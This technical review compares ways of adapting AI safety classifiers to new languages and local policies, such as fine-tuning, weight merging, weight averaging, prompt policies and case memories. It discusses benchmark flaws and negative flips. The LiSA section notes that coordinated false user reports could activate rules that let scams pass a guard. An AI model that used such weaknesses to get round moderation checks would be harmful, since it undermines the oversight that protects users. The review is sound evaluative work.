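The final mix beat Singlish alone by 15.6 to 41.5 points. These gains by themselves would raise a 17-test average by about 4.5 points, so the two experiments probably used different tests or different versions of the data.

GPT-4o-mini's translations of the Singlish comments lowered the score on every Tamil test. After reading a sample, the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini often lost the toxicity or missed the context. A softened translation that keeps its "unsafe" label teaches the head to flag harmless text. CultureGuard discarded translations whose verdict had changed, but this experiment apparently had no such check.

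Some public datasets also reduced F1, by as much as 30%, and the team dropped Aegis 2.0, Aya Red-teaming and HateXplain. Aegis 2.0 can still be useful elsewhere, since CREST was built on it. The developers judged each dataset by its effect on their own tests, so a dataset that protected against a harm missing from those tests would have seemed useless.

### LionGuard on general English tests

Tan and colleagues also ran both versions and Llama Guard 3 on four English tests. SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts.

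| English test, F1 | LionGuard 1 | LionGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 35.0 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 55.8 | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| SORRY-Bench | 31.6 | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 34.7 | 100.0 | 87.6 |

SimpleSafetyTests contains no safe prompts, so precision is always 100% and F1 = 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. LionGuard 1's F1 of 34.7% therefore means that it caught only about 21% of the prompts. Foo and Khoo had trained it only on Singaporean comments, so it never had general English coverage to forget. They had also warned that it might not generalize to other domains and languages.

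LionGuard 2 is far better than the first version on all four tests, but nobody can attribute the gain to a single cause. The developers changed the encoder, the head, the list of harms and the models that supplied the labels. They also added English texts and rewritten comments, and cut the training set by 70%. The encoder probably accounts for a large part of the gain. When they kept the new data and head but used BGE-M3, a relative of the first version's encoder, F1 on Singlish fell from 88.1% to 51.9%. They report no English scores for that swap.

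On the two tests that include safe examples, LionGuard 2 scores 5.5 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails and 11.7 points lower on OpenAI's data. An operator that replaced Llama Guard 3 with LionGuard 2 could therefore lose accuracy on text like OpenAI's. The lead on BeaverTails is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because if 58% of the test examples were unsafe, flagging everything would also score 73.7%.

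### Harms outside the six categories

To compare systems with different taxonomies, Tan and colleagues mapped each system's labels onto LionGuard 2's six categories and excluded labels that didn't fit. Llama Guard 3's categories for privacy, intellectual property, elections and specialized advice have no counterpart in LionGuard 2. An operator who switched from Llama Guard 3 to LionGuard 2 would lose all four, but the loss wouldn't affect these scores.

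The tests shrank in the same way. Of SORRY-Bench's 45 categories, 16 have no match, including fake news, the promotion of extremist content, and medical, legal and financial advice. The team lists 6,090 examples from this benchmark, which is 29 × 210, so it probably removed those 16 categories and kept the other 29, with 210 examples each.

Leaving out categories can also raise competing guards' scores. Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2% on OpenAI's data here, but 78.7% when PolyGuard's developers tested it. Part of the difference may come from ignoring its flags for the excluded harms, which would have been false alarms under OpenAI's labels.

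The categories that do count reveal weaknesses that the overall score hides. On BeaverTails, the paper gives category scores for Llama Guard 4 but not for Llama Guard 3:

| BeaverTails, F1 | LionGuard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 73.7 | 67.0 |
| Hate, milder level | 39.5 | 51.6 |
| Violence | 21.6 | 37.9 |
| Self-harm, milder level | 50.8 | 61.9 |
| Illegal activity | 61.2 | 60.0 |
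| Insults | 41.0 | 0.6 |

LionGuard 2 has the better overall verdict but is well behind on violence, hate and self-harm. Llama Guard 4's score on insults reflects the mapping more than the guard, because the guard has no category for insults and the mapping uses its defamation category instead.

LionGuard 2's overall output can also flag a text when none of its six category outputs does. This happened for 10% of the Singlish texts in RabakBench, while the reverse happened for 0.6%. Tan and colleagues call the mismatch conservative and conclude that no harmful text escapes, but comparing the outputs with each other can't reveal a harm that all of them miss.

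*SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard for eight languages used in Southeast Asia. The guard leaves out Khmer and Lao because no safety benchmarks exist for them.

### Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on Singlish

Before settling on a frozen encoder, the LionGuard 2 team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 using LoRA at rank 8. Training for two epochs on about 31,000 Singlish sentences took 16 hours on one GPU. The fine-tuned model scored an F1 of 89.8% on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 55.2% for the original Llama Guard 3 and 85.8% for a LionGuard head in the same pilot.

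The team could have measured directly whether the fine-tuned guard kept its original coverage, since they had the four English tests and the original guard's scores on them. But they retested it only on their own test set and on RabakBench's Singlish texts. The paper and its appendices give the training settings and those two local scores, but no results on the English tests for the fine-tuned version.

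A loss in English is plausible here, because the local labels probably changed the policy as well as the language. LionGuard 2's taxonomy treats personal insults as unsafe and classes strong swearing as misconduct even when it targets nobody. Llama Guard 3 has no category for either. Training on such labels could make the guard flag English profanity that it used to pass.

### Llama Guard 3 in Polish, retested in English

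*PL-Guard* reports the retest that the Singapore team left out. Researchers at NASK, Poland's national research institute, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 6,487 Polish prompts and replies, then on two larger mixes that added translated data. They tested each version on replies from WildGuard's English test set, on a Polish translation of that set, and on 900 Polish texts of their own.

The scores below are macro F1, in percent. For safe/unsafe verdicts, macro F1 weights the two classes equally, so a guard that flags everything would score only about 44% on the 900 Polish texts.

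| Polish training data | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, Polish | Own test, safe/unsafe | Own test, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 78.9 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| 6,487 examples | 79.6 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 56.3 |
| Plus 8,029 from WildGuard | 80.3 | 79.3 | 88.6 | 57.5 |
| Plus 135,497 from PolyGuard | 83.6 | 83.6 | 93.8 | 48.5 |

The second row is the clearest evidence because that version was trained only on the team's own Polish examples. Its English score rose by 0.7 points, which is too little to call an improvement without repeated runs, but it shows no sign of a general loss. The later gains in English are less informative because both added datasets draw on WildGuard's training data, so those versions were trained on Polish translations of material much like the test. The paper's discussion describes the original guard as scoring higher in English, which contradicts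 the paper's own table.

The Polish result is stronger than Taiwan's, because Chu and colleagues took the original guard's English score from another paper. It also fits the prediction that a new language with unchanged rules causes little conflict. The Polish team kept Llama Guard's categories and input format, and had people correct the guard's own verdicts to produce the training labels, so many of the labels must have matched those verdicts.

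Adding the PolyGuard data raised the safe/unsafe score by 5.2 points but lowered the category score, shown in the last column, by 9 points. PolyGuard often assigns several categories to a text, and the Polish team kept only the first, which may have taught the guard less suitable labels. On an English translation of the test, the category score fell less, from 58.7% to 55.6%. However, the table's labels suggest that those versions were trained on English translations, while the paper's text describes only Polish data. Even when the guard correctly flags a text as unsafe, the category matters to a service that answers self-harm messages with a helpline number but blocks requests for fraud.

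The team also trained a much smaller classifier from HerBERT, a language model for Polish. When trained on all the data, it scored 93.5% on the Polish test, almost the same as Llama Guard 3, and was much better at naming the categories (66.3%). It scored only 63.7% on WildGuard's English replies. It suits a service that handles only Polish, but replacing Llama Guard 3 with it would sharply reduce English coverage.

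### Japanese and Arabic guards

*WildGuardTestJP* (Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, 2026) translated WildGuard's test set into Japanese and trained two guards on a Japanese translation of WildGuard's training data. The guards' names suggest that they started from general language models rather than from WildGuard's weights.

| Japanese test, F1 | Original WildGuard | Sarashina version, 7B | Llama 3 version, 8B |
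|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 77.3 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Harmful replies | 67.1 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| Refusals | 89.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |

The new guards are about 10 points better at detecting harm in Japanese but slightly worse at recognizing when a chatbot has refused a request, a third task from the original WildGuard. Kavumba and colleagues report no English scores, although every Japanese test item has an English original with the same label. Running the new guards on those originals would have provided a parallel English test with almost no extra work.

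*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), a project in Qatar, does report results in both English and Arabic. It trained guards on English safety data together with Arabic translations. Across five public tests, the 2-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 84% in English and 82% in Arabic, compared with 86% and 57% for WildGuard and 81% and 76% for Llama Guard 3. FanarGuard started from a general model, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Most of the gap with WildGuard in English comes from XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where FanarGuard scored 89% and WildGuard 95%.

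FanarGuard gives each reply two separate scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for fit with Arab cultural norms. If a user asks whether it is acceptable to eat frog meat and a chatbot answers that it is a delicacy, the answer can score well on harmlessness and badly on cultural fit. Operators set a threshold for each score, so they can apply a cultural rule without changing the safety verdict.

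### False alarms on everyday prompts

A classifier that scores best on a local benchmark can still perform poorly on real user prompts. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Polish classifiers on 6,885 texts in five categories. They compared the smaller one with NASK's HerBERT classifier on real user prompts. The HerBERT classifier had a false positive rate of 4.70% and a precision of 31.55%, so more than two thirds of its flags were wrong. The smaller Bielik Guard classifier had a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 77.65%.

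If both sets of figures come from the same prompts, each classifier correctly flagged about 22 harmful prompts for every 1,000 safe ones. The HerBERT classifier also flagged 47 of those safe prompts, and Bielik Guard flagged 6. Part of the gap may come from the labels. The HerBERT classifier covers 14 categories, including privacy and elections, and a correct flag in either of those two would count as a false alarm under a five-category policy that omits them.

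The Taiwanese classifier's low false positive rate of 0.2% also depends on the choice of test texts. Chu and colleagues drew their safe examples from texts that automated toxicity filters had already scored as low risk, so the test contained few harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. It did contain political questions, which caused 18 of the 21 false alarms from Qwen3Guard's strict setting. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

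The Taiwanese labels also changed the policy slightly. Annotators marked a sensitive prompt as safe if they thought the chatbot could handle it without being blocked. A guard trained on those labels may start to pass borderline English prompts that Llama Guard 3 used to flag. The project's single F1 score in English might not show the change.

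## Experiments that combine the weights of two models

A team can also localize a safety classifier without local safety examples by combining its weights with those of a model trained on the local language. KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, did this with Llama Guard 3 and raised its F1 on Korean text from 82.05% to 91.62%. The merged classifier also produced more false alarms, and KT published no English scores for it.

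### How Guard Vector works

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, describe KT's method, which uses three models with the same architecture:

1. Subtract the weights of Llama 3.1, the general model behind Llama Guard 3, from the weights of Llama Guard 3. The difference, called the guard vector, contains everything that safety training changed.
2. Choose a version of Llama 3.1 that someone has already trained further in Korean. KT used one from the games company NCSoft.
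3. Add the guard vector to the Korean model's weights.

The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_Korean + (θ_guard − θ_base)

The method adds the guard vector, without scaling it, to the Korean model's weights in all but three kinds of layer. The merged guard keeps the Korean model's weights unchanged in the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers; the output layer, which scores every possible next token; and the normalization layers, which keep the activations in a steady range.

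Rearranging the formula gives

θ_merged = θ_guard + (θ_Korean − θ_base)

So the merged layers combine Llama Guard 3's weights with all the weight changes from Korean training. Those changes could alter the guard's English verdicts, just as fine-tuning could. But the merge uses no local safety labels, so it avoids the problems caused by labels that contradict the old policy or by too many unsafe examples.

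### Korean scores and Kanana Safeguard

KT's team tested the guards on chatbot replies, without the users' questions. Their own test has 7,342 replies to harmful questions in 11 categories, and a public test called Kor Ethical QA has 29,146. Half the replies in each are unsafe.

| Guard | KT's test: F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Kor Ethical QA: F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
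| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05% | 69.63% | 0.08% | 83.29% | 71.39% | 0.03% |
| Merged guard | 91.62% | 84.88% | 0.41% | 94.80% | 90.44% | 0.37% |
| Kanana Safeguard | 93.45% | 89.35% | 1.88% | 80.20% | 99.06% | 47.98% |

The merge raised recall by 15 and 19 points, but lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold might have achieved some of that gain without merging. The guard missed about 30% of the unsafe replies while flagging almost no safe ones, so its threshold may have been too high for Korean. KT's team used the guard's written verdicts instead of its scores, so they never tried a lower threshold.

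Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned directly on Korean examples scored well above the merged guard on KT's test, at 96.31%, but slightly below it on Kor Ethical QA, at 94.16%. The training labels followed the same policy as KT's test, which probably explains the difference. Merging first and then fine-tuning on the same examples gave the best results, 98.38% on KT's test and 97.75% on Kor Ethical QA.

Kakao (2025) built Kanana Safeguard, a Korean guard with 8 billion parameters, on its own language model and released it in May 2025. According to Kakao's *AI’s self-protection system*, the company made most of the training data itself, starting from examples by professional labellers. Without any such data, the merged guard came within two points of Kanana Safeguard on KT's test. The merged guard scored far higher on Kor Ethical QA, because Kanana Safeguard flagged almost half the safe replies.

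The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kanana Safeguard. Kakao designed it to judge a reply together with the user's question, which KT's test left out. KT's categories also include copyright violations and claims that an AI has emotions, which are not among Kanana Safeguard's seven categories. Kakao cautions that a "safe" verdict means only that the text falls outside those seven.

### Other languages and another guard

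KT's team repeated the merge with other language models, and with Google's ShieldGemma in place of Llama Guard 3. The last column gives the F1 score a classifier would get by flagging every text.

| Guard and test | Original guard, F1 | Merged guard, F1 | Flagging everything, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Korean (a different Korean model) | 83.29% | 87.38% | 66.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Chinese | 43.52% | 48.14% | 66.7% |
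| Llama Guard 3, Japanese | 73.40% | 80.66% | 59.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Korean (KT's test) | 63.79% | 74.39% | 66.7% |
| ShieldGemma, Korean (translated WildGuard test) | 35.07% | 45.36% | 28.7% |

Every merge raised F1, which is good evidence that the method works on more than one model. But the Chinese guard still scored far below a guard that flags everything. This table doesn't give recall or false positive rates for the merged guards, so part of each gain could come from flagging more text, both harmful and safe.

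The gain also depends heavily on the choice of language model. The Korean model in the first row gained 4.1 points on Kor Ethical QA, compared with 11.5 for NCSoft's. So although a team can build a merged guard without local labels, it needs some to choose between the candidates.

### False alarms on harmless and unfinished replies

Another test contains 108 harmless Korean replies that a guard might flag because of an alarming word. They come from a collection that includes advice on gutting a fish. Korean also has its own harmless phrases that contain alarming words. Marker-Inc-Korea's *K-SafeGuard*, which describes another Korean guard, gives the example of "narcotic gimbap", a rice roll so tasty it seems addictive.

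The merge lowered accuracy on these replies from 99.1% to 95.4%, with five false alarms instead of one. With so few replies, the difference could easily be chance. KT's larger test gives firmer evidence that the merge increased false alarms. They rose only from 3 to 15 among 3,671 safe replies, but the paired test gives a p-value below 0.01 no matter how many errors the two models share.

Streaming causes much larger losses. KT's team simulated it by running each guard after every 100 characters and counting a reply as flagged if any check flagged it. They also fine-tuned the merged guard on either complete replies or fragments cut every 100 characters. Fragments of an unsafe reply counted as safe until the harmful part began.

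| Guard | F1, complete and streamed | False positive rate, complete and streamed | Accuracy on the 108 harmless replies, complete and streamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05%, 85.64% | 0.08%, 0.54% | 99.1%, 88.9% |
| Merged guard | 91.62%, 92.52% | 0.41%, 2.56% | 95.4%, 88.9% |
| Kanana Safeguard | 93.45%, 90.38% | 1.88%, 12.94% | 75.9%, 63.9% |
| Merged, tuned on complete replies | 98.84%, 83.61% | 0.93%, 38.95% | 90.7%, 26.9% |
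| Merged, tuned on fragments | 98.38%, 98.36% | 0.82%, 1.14% | 99.1%, 98.1% |

(The first two measures are from KT's 7,342 replies.)

The version tuned on complete replies had the best F1 on complete replies, so a team that ran only that test would have chosen it. When the replies were streamed, it flagged 39% of the safe ones. Repeated checks alone can't explain this, because the safe replies averaged at most about 2.9 fragments each. At the original error rate of 0.93% per check, no more than about 2.7% of them would have been flagged. The guard must have misclassified the unfinished text itself, which was absent from its training data.

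Tuning on fragments almost removed the problem, although the guard still flagged unsafe replies late, after an average of 49% of the text had appeared. The difference on the 108 harmless replies, 26.9% against 98.1%, may also have arisen because the version tuned on fragments had trained on 904 examples from the same collection as this test, and the other version had not.

More frequent checks also made the merged guard perform worse before any tuning. When KT's team ran it every 50 characters instead of every 100, its false positive rate on their test rose from 2.56% to 10.84%. Llama Guard 3's rate rose from 0.54% to 5.20%.

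### No English or category scores

*Guard Vector* doesn't report an English test of any merged guard, either in its main results or in its appendices. It gives the number of test examples in each harm category but no results by category. Those results would have been informative, because KT's test has between 284 and 384 unsafe replies in every category, enough to detect a 10-point fall in recall from 90%. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) presents the guard as part of a product called SafetyGuard and repeats the overall Korean scores. On the model card for the version tuned on fragments, K-intelligence's *Content Binary Guard*, KT does not guarantee performance in languages other than Korean.

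*SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Samsung SDS guard, measured an average F1 of 0.76 for Kakao's Kanana Safeguard across five English tests, compared with 0.62 for Llama Guard 4. On Samsung's own Korean test, Kanana Safeguard scored 0.896 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.827. A guard built for Korean can therefore work reasonably well in English. But Kakao did not build Kanana Safeguard from an English guard, so these scores don't show what a merge preserves.

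Experiments on chat models are a reason to run the missing test. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public LoRA adapters (sets of small trained matrices) to a Llama 3.1 chat model. A simple merge lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on a mathematics test and 18.3 on a programming test, while a merge with a scaling factor of 0.5 scored within a standard error of the original model. KT's method adds only one difference, so it may do less damage, but it uses no scaling. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding skills to safety-trained chat models by merging made them less safe.

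Aharon and colleagues also recommend checking that each adapter came from the stated base model and that it changes the weights by more than a trivial amount. When they tried to repeat their experiment on a Mistral model, two of the four candidate adapters failed these checks. The first check also matters for Guard Vector, because two models can have weight matrices of the same shape and still come from different base models.

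### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging offers a way to undo part of a localization that went too far. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, developed it to reduce negative flips after an update. They continued training the old model on the old and new data together, then took a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

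θ_average = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 gives the old one. The value of α was chosen using held-out examples.

They tested the method on small RoBERTa classifiers that sort voice assistant requests, banking questions and news articles. Depending on the experiment, the update added either examples of existing classes or new classes. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the negative flip rate, averaged over ten runs.

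| Update | Retrained from RoBERTa | Trained further from the old model | Averaged with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, voice assistant | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
| More examples, banking | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
| More examples, news | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |
| New classes, voice assistant | 83.9%, 3.2% | 83.8%, 2.4% | 83.2%, 1.4% |
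| New classes, banking | 86.5%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.8% | 86.0%, 1.0% |
| New classes, news | 87.9%, 3.5% | 87.9%, 4.2% | 87.6%, 3.6% |

In five of the six experiments, averaging produced at most half as many negative flips as full retraining and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. It gave no benefit over retraining when the update added a new class of news. Averaging four newly trained models before mixing in the old one reduced flips further, from 1.4% to 0.9% in the first row.

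For averaging to work, the new model has to be trained starting from the old one. A model retrained from RoBERTa ended up about three times as far from the old weights as one that started from them, and averaging its weights with the old ones gave high loss and low accuracy. Elastic weight consolidation reduced flips about as well as averaging in several experiments, but it nearly doubled the training time, and every new penalty strength required another training run. With averaging, a team can try many values of α after training once.

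For a guard localized with LoRA, the calculation is even simpler. The old weight matrix is W and the new one is W + BA, so the average is

α × W + (1 − α) × (W + BA) = W + (1 − α) × BA

The team only has to multiply the LoRA update by a number between 0 and 1. It could try ten values, count the negative flips in each harm category, and pick the largest value that keeps those counts within its limits.

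Averaging could be less effective for localization than in these experiments, for two reasons. First, Schumann and colleagues had all the old training data, so averaging only had to reduce scattered flips in a model that had largely avoided forgetting. A team with only local data may start with a model that has forgotten much more. Second, when an update in the experiments added new classes, accuracy on those classes fell rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated the average. A guard newly trained to recognize "ceca" as a slur might likewise lose that ability before averaging restores its old classifications of fraud.

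I found no published test of this kind of averaging on a safety guard. KT already has the weights to run a close equivalent. It could add the Korean weight changes to Llama Guard 3 at several strengths and measure recall and false alarms in both languages.

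## Experiments that keep local rules outside the weights

An organisation can also leave a guard's weights unchanged and put the local rules in the prompt, a memory of past errors, or a library of decided cases, or it can add a step that translates local text into English. Removing the addition restores the original guard, so no old ability is permanently lost. But the guard can still lose original coverage while the addition is running. The size of that loss depends on how many of the old texts the addition affects, and none of the main experiments on these designs reports the number of negative flips.

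### A limit on negative flips

Suppose an add-on fires only under some condition, for example when a text resembles a stored case, and the original guard handles everything else as before. Where the add-on doesn't fire, the old and new verdicts are identical. Negative flips can therefore occur only where it does fire, and

negative flip rate ≤ firing rate on the old test

The same reasoning applies to translation. If a language detector mistakes 0.5% of English messages for another language and sends them to a translator, at most 0.5% of English verdicts can flip. The actual figure should be lower, because many of those messages will get the same verdict after translation.

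A team can measure an add-on's firing rate without labels. If the add-on fires on none of 3,000 old messages, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.1%. Getting the same bound by counting negative flips would take 3,000 labelled messages.

The limit applies to the test as a whole. In the earlier example of ten categories with 100 unsafe prompts each, a rule that fires on only 3% of the prompts could cause the entire 30-point fall in fraud recall if all 30 of those prompts were about fraud, so the team should measure the firing rate within each category.

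Some add-ons can change verdicts in only one direction. If a team runs a local classifier beside the original guard and blocks any text that either one flags, recall on the original harms can't fall. The false positive rate can still rise, by at most the share of safe texts that the local classifier flags. An add-on that only grants exemptions can't add false alarms, but it can let through harms that the original guard would have blocked.

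These limits assume that the original guard gives the same verdicts whenever the add-on does not intervene. In practice, a few verdicts will change, as some answers did when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model.

Adding a rule to the prompt can change the guard's verdict on any text, because the guard processes the whole prompt before every verdict. A rule about refunds can shift its score on a question about poisons. One way to avoid this is to run the guard twice, once with the old prompt and once with only the new rule, and block the text if either run flags it. *SingGuard* describes a guard that needs less computation because it checks the rules in parallel, isolated from one another, and processes the shared text only once. If any single violation makes the verdict "unsafe", adding another isolated rule can't undo an existing detection. Isolation doesn't help with exceptions,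 such as a medical service's permission to discuss anatomy, because an exception has to change how an old rule applies.

### Policies in the prompt: DynaGuard and AdaGuard

Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard from Qwen3, a family of general language models, to judge a conversation against whatever policy the prompt contains. Half of the supervised training data was conversations under custom policies, and half was ordinary safety data with the harm definitions rewritten as rules. The 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 81.1% on six safety tests and 73.1% on the team's own test of custom rules. WildGuard, a guard with fixed categories, scored 80.0% and 20.9% on the same tests. A guard can evidently learn to apply custom rules and still do well on standard harms.

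The two abilities did compete in a smaller experiment, where the team trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on different mixes:

| Training data | WildGuard test, F1 | Custom rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, twice as many supervised examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Doubling the mixed data raised the score on custom rules by 5.1 points but lowered the score on WildGuard's test by 2.7. The main results don't include the most important test for localization, which is to add a local rule to a safety policy and rerun the old safety examples.

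In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3Guard, a finished guard with fixed categories, to apply policies of up to 100 rules. The resulting guard examines a record of what a user asked and what an AI agent did, writes a short explanation and lists the rules that the agent broke. Some of its 10,939 training examples pair the same record with two policies that require opposite verdicts. Others keep the policy and change what the agent did. Others reorder the rules or add relevant ones that the agent didn't break, which should teach the guard to keep its verdict when a new rule doesn't apply.

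Feng and colleagues tested the guards on 1,000 agent records of their own and on DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' test of custom rules. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the results were:

| Guard | Agent records: recall | Agent records: false positive rate | DynaBench: recall | DynaBench: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 26.2% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| DynaGuard | 73.0% | 44.8% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
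| AdaGuard | 82.2% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 21.4% |

Each policy-conditioned guard raised far fewer false alarms on its own developers' test than on the other team's. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard that accepts any policy will accurately apply an unfamiliar kind of policy.

Feng and colleagues didn't retest AdaGuard on Qwen3Guard's original benchmarks, so it is unclear whether it kept the original coverage. Teaching a guard to follow policies changes its weights and can cause forgetting, like any other fine-tuning. But the developer takes this risk only once, before release, and each local team can then add rules without further training.

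Hoover and colleagues found that plain Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. AdaGuard's accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules was 88.4%, close to its overall 89.5%, but the groups contain different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Software can also cut off a long prompt, and a guard can't enforce a rule in the missing part. When Feng and colleagues tested Laya, a small decision model with a short input limit, its software truncated the input in all 1,000 agent examples.

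### Changing the policy without changing the verdict

A policy in the prompt is useful only if it affects the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests this for image guards with PolicyShiftBench, a set of 265 images that each appear under several policies. Its policy-shift score uses pairs of prompts with the same image and harm category but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts as correct only if the guard gets both verdicts right, so random guessing would score about 25%.

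| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 score far below random guessing because they nearly always give the same verdict under both policies. This would preserve original coverage well, but only because the local policy has almost no effect.

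PolicyShiftGuard's developers trained it on pairs in which the same image appeared with a policy that forbids it and one that doesn't. They penalized the model if its "unsafe" score wasn't clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image. Removing the penalty lowered the average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2%. With the penalty, F1 was 86.8% on the kinds of policy used in training but only 67.0% on held-out policies. Most of the policies were in English, so the results don't show how well a guard would apply rules written in Malay or Polish.

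Text guards may respond better than image guards to rules supplied in the input. BabelGuard, for example, caught more violations of rules it had never trained on when its input included the text of those rules.

The policy-shift score covers only verdicts that should change, so it doesn't measure negative flips, which occur among verdicts that should stay the same. SingGuard's developers built a test of 2,000 examples that includes both kinds of verdict. It has content that a new rule should switch from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and content that should keep its verdict, with irrelevant rules as distractors. SingGuard reached an average accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for the general model it started from. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, and many of those errors could be negative flips, but the average doesn't separate the two kinds of verdict.

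### A memory of reported errors

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, keep the guard fixed and build a memory of rules from the mistakes that users report. The system works as follows:

1. During the day, users report wrong verdicts.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger language model turns the reports into at most three general rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something.
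3. The system groups similar past cases. If a group contains both allowed and refused cases, the system adds narrower rules that describe how they differ.
4. For each new request, the system looks up the most similar rules and adds them to the guard's prompt. It uses a general rule only if enough evidence supports it. If no rule qualifies, the original guard decides with its original prompt.

To weigh the evidence for a general rule, the system counts the reports that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. It then takes the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, and requires at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to

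confidence = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

Four supporting reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five.

The fallback in step 4 would limit negative flips, but Kim and colleagues don't report how often the system uses it. Their published settings cap how many rules a search can return but don't give a minimum similarity. Without a minimum, a search for the nearest rules always finds something, and because narrow rules don't need to pass the evidence check, even one in memory would affect every verdict. The limit on negative flips would then be 100%.

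The experiment simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three English benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent actions. The guard was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general model prompted to allow or refuse each action. To imitate unreliable users, the team reversed the labels of some reports. The scores are macro F1 on held-out cases:

| Method | No reversed reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
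| Guard without memory | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Memory of past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| General rules, no evidence check | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

The evidence check matters most when reports are unreliable. With 20% reversed, removing the check from LiSA lowered its score from 91.7% to 85.4%.

Random errors are easier to handle than coordinated false reports. People who want a scam to pass could submit the same false report many times, and five reports are enough to activate a rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that live reports may be correlated or systematically wrong. Another weakness is that their method counts every report from the same day with the matching label as support for a new rule, whatever the report's subject. If all six reports on one day concern missed harms, each rule written from them starts with six supporting reports and passes the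 check immediately.

One learned rule, with 170 supporting reports and two contradicting ones, allowed people in confidential roles to share general or public information. The rule works well on privacy questions, but it might also apply to a request to assemble a stranger's home address from public records. The held-out cases came from the same benchmarks as the reports, so the experiment can't show whether such rules make the classifier miss harms elsewhere.

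### A library of decided cases

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. A frozen model summarises each post and keeps its riskiest phrases word for word, and another frozen model turns the summary into an embedding. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have already labelled. The new post gets the most common label among those of the 16 that are similar enough to it. If none are, a person decides. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them.

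If only the labels change, a verdict can flip only when at least one relabelled case is among the voters. This limit can be very loose. If moderators relabelled a random 20% of the library, the chance that a post had at least one relabelled case among its 16 neighbours would be

1 − 0.8^16 ≈ 97%

Real policy changes concern particular subjects, so they should affect fewer posts than this. Voting also adds some protection. If one label leads by 12 votes to 4, at least four of the winning votes have to switch before the verdict can change.

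Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, each labelled safe, low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. They used 40,000 to build CaseLaw's library and set aside 5,000 for testing. A revised policy changed 10,000 of the labels. After the library update, CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, and its average precision from 84.6% to 82.9%. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model's recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, and its precision from 77.2% to 65.1%.

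The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, because Lu and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the fine-tuned model for the new policy. Without retraining, it would correctly classify about 77% of the posts whose labels didn't change, which would make up about 61% of all posts, plus some of the relabelled posts that it had previously misclassified. The total would be close to the published 65.6%, so the experiment may have compared an updated library with an outdated classifier.

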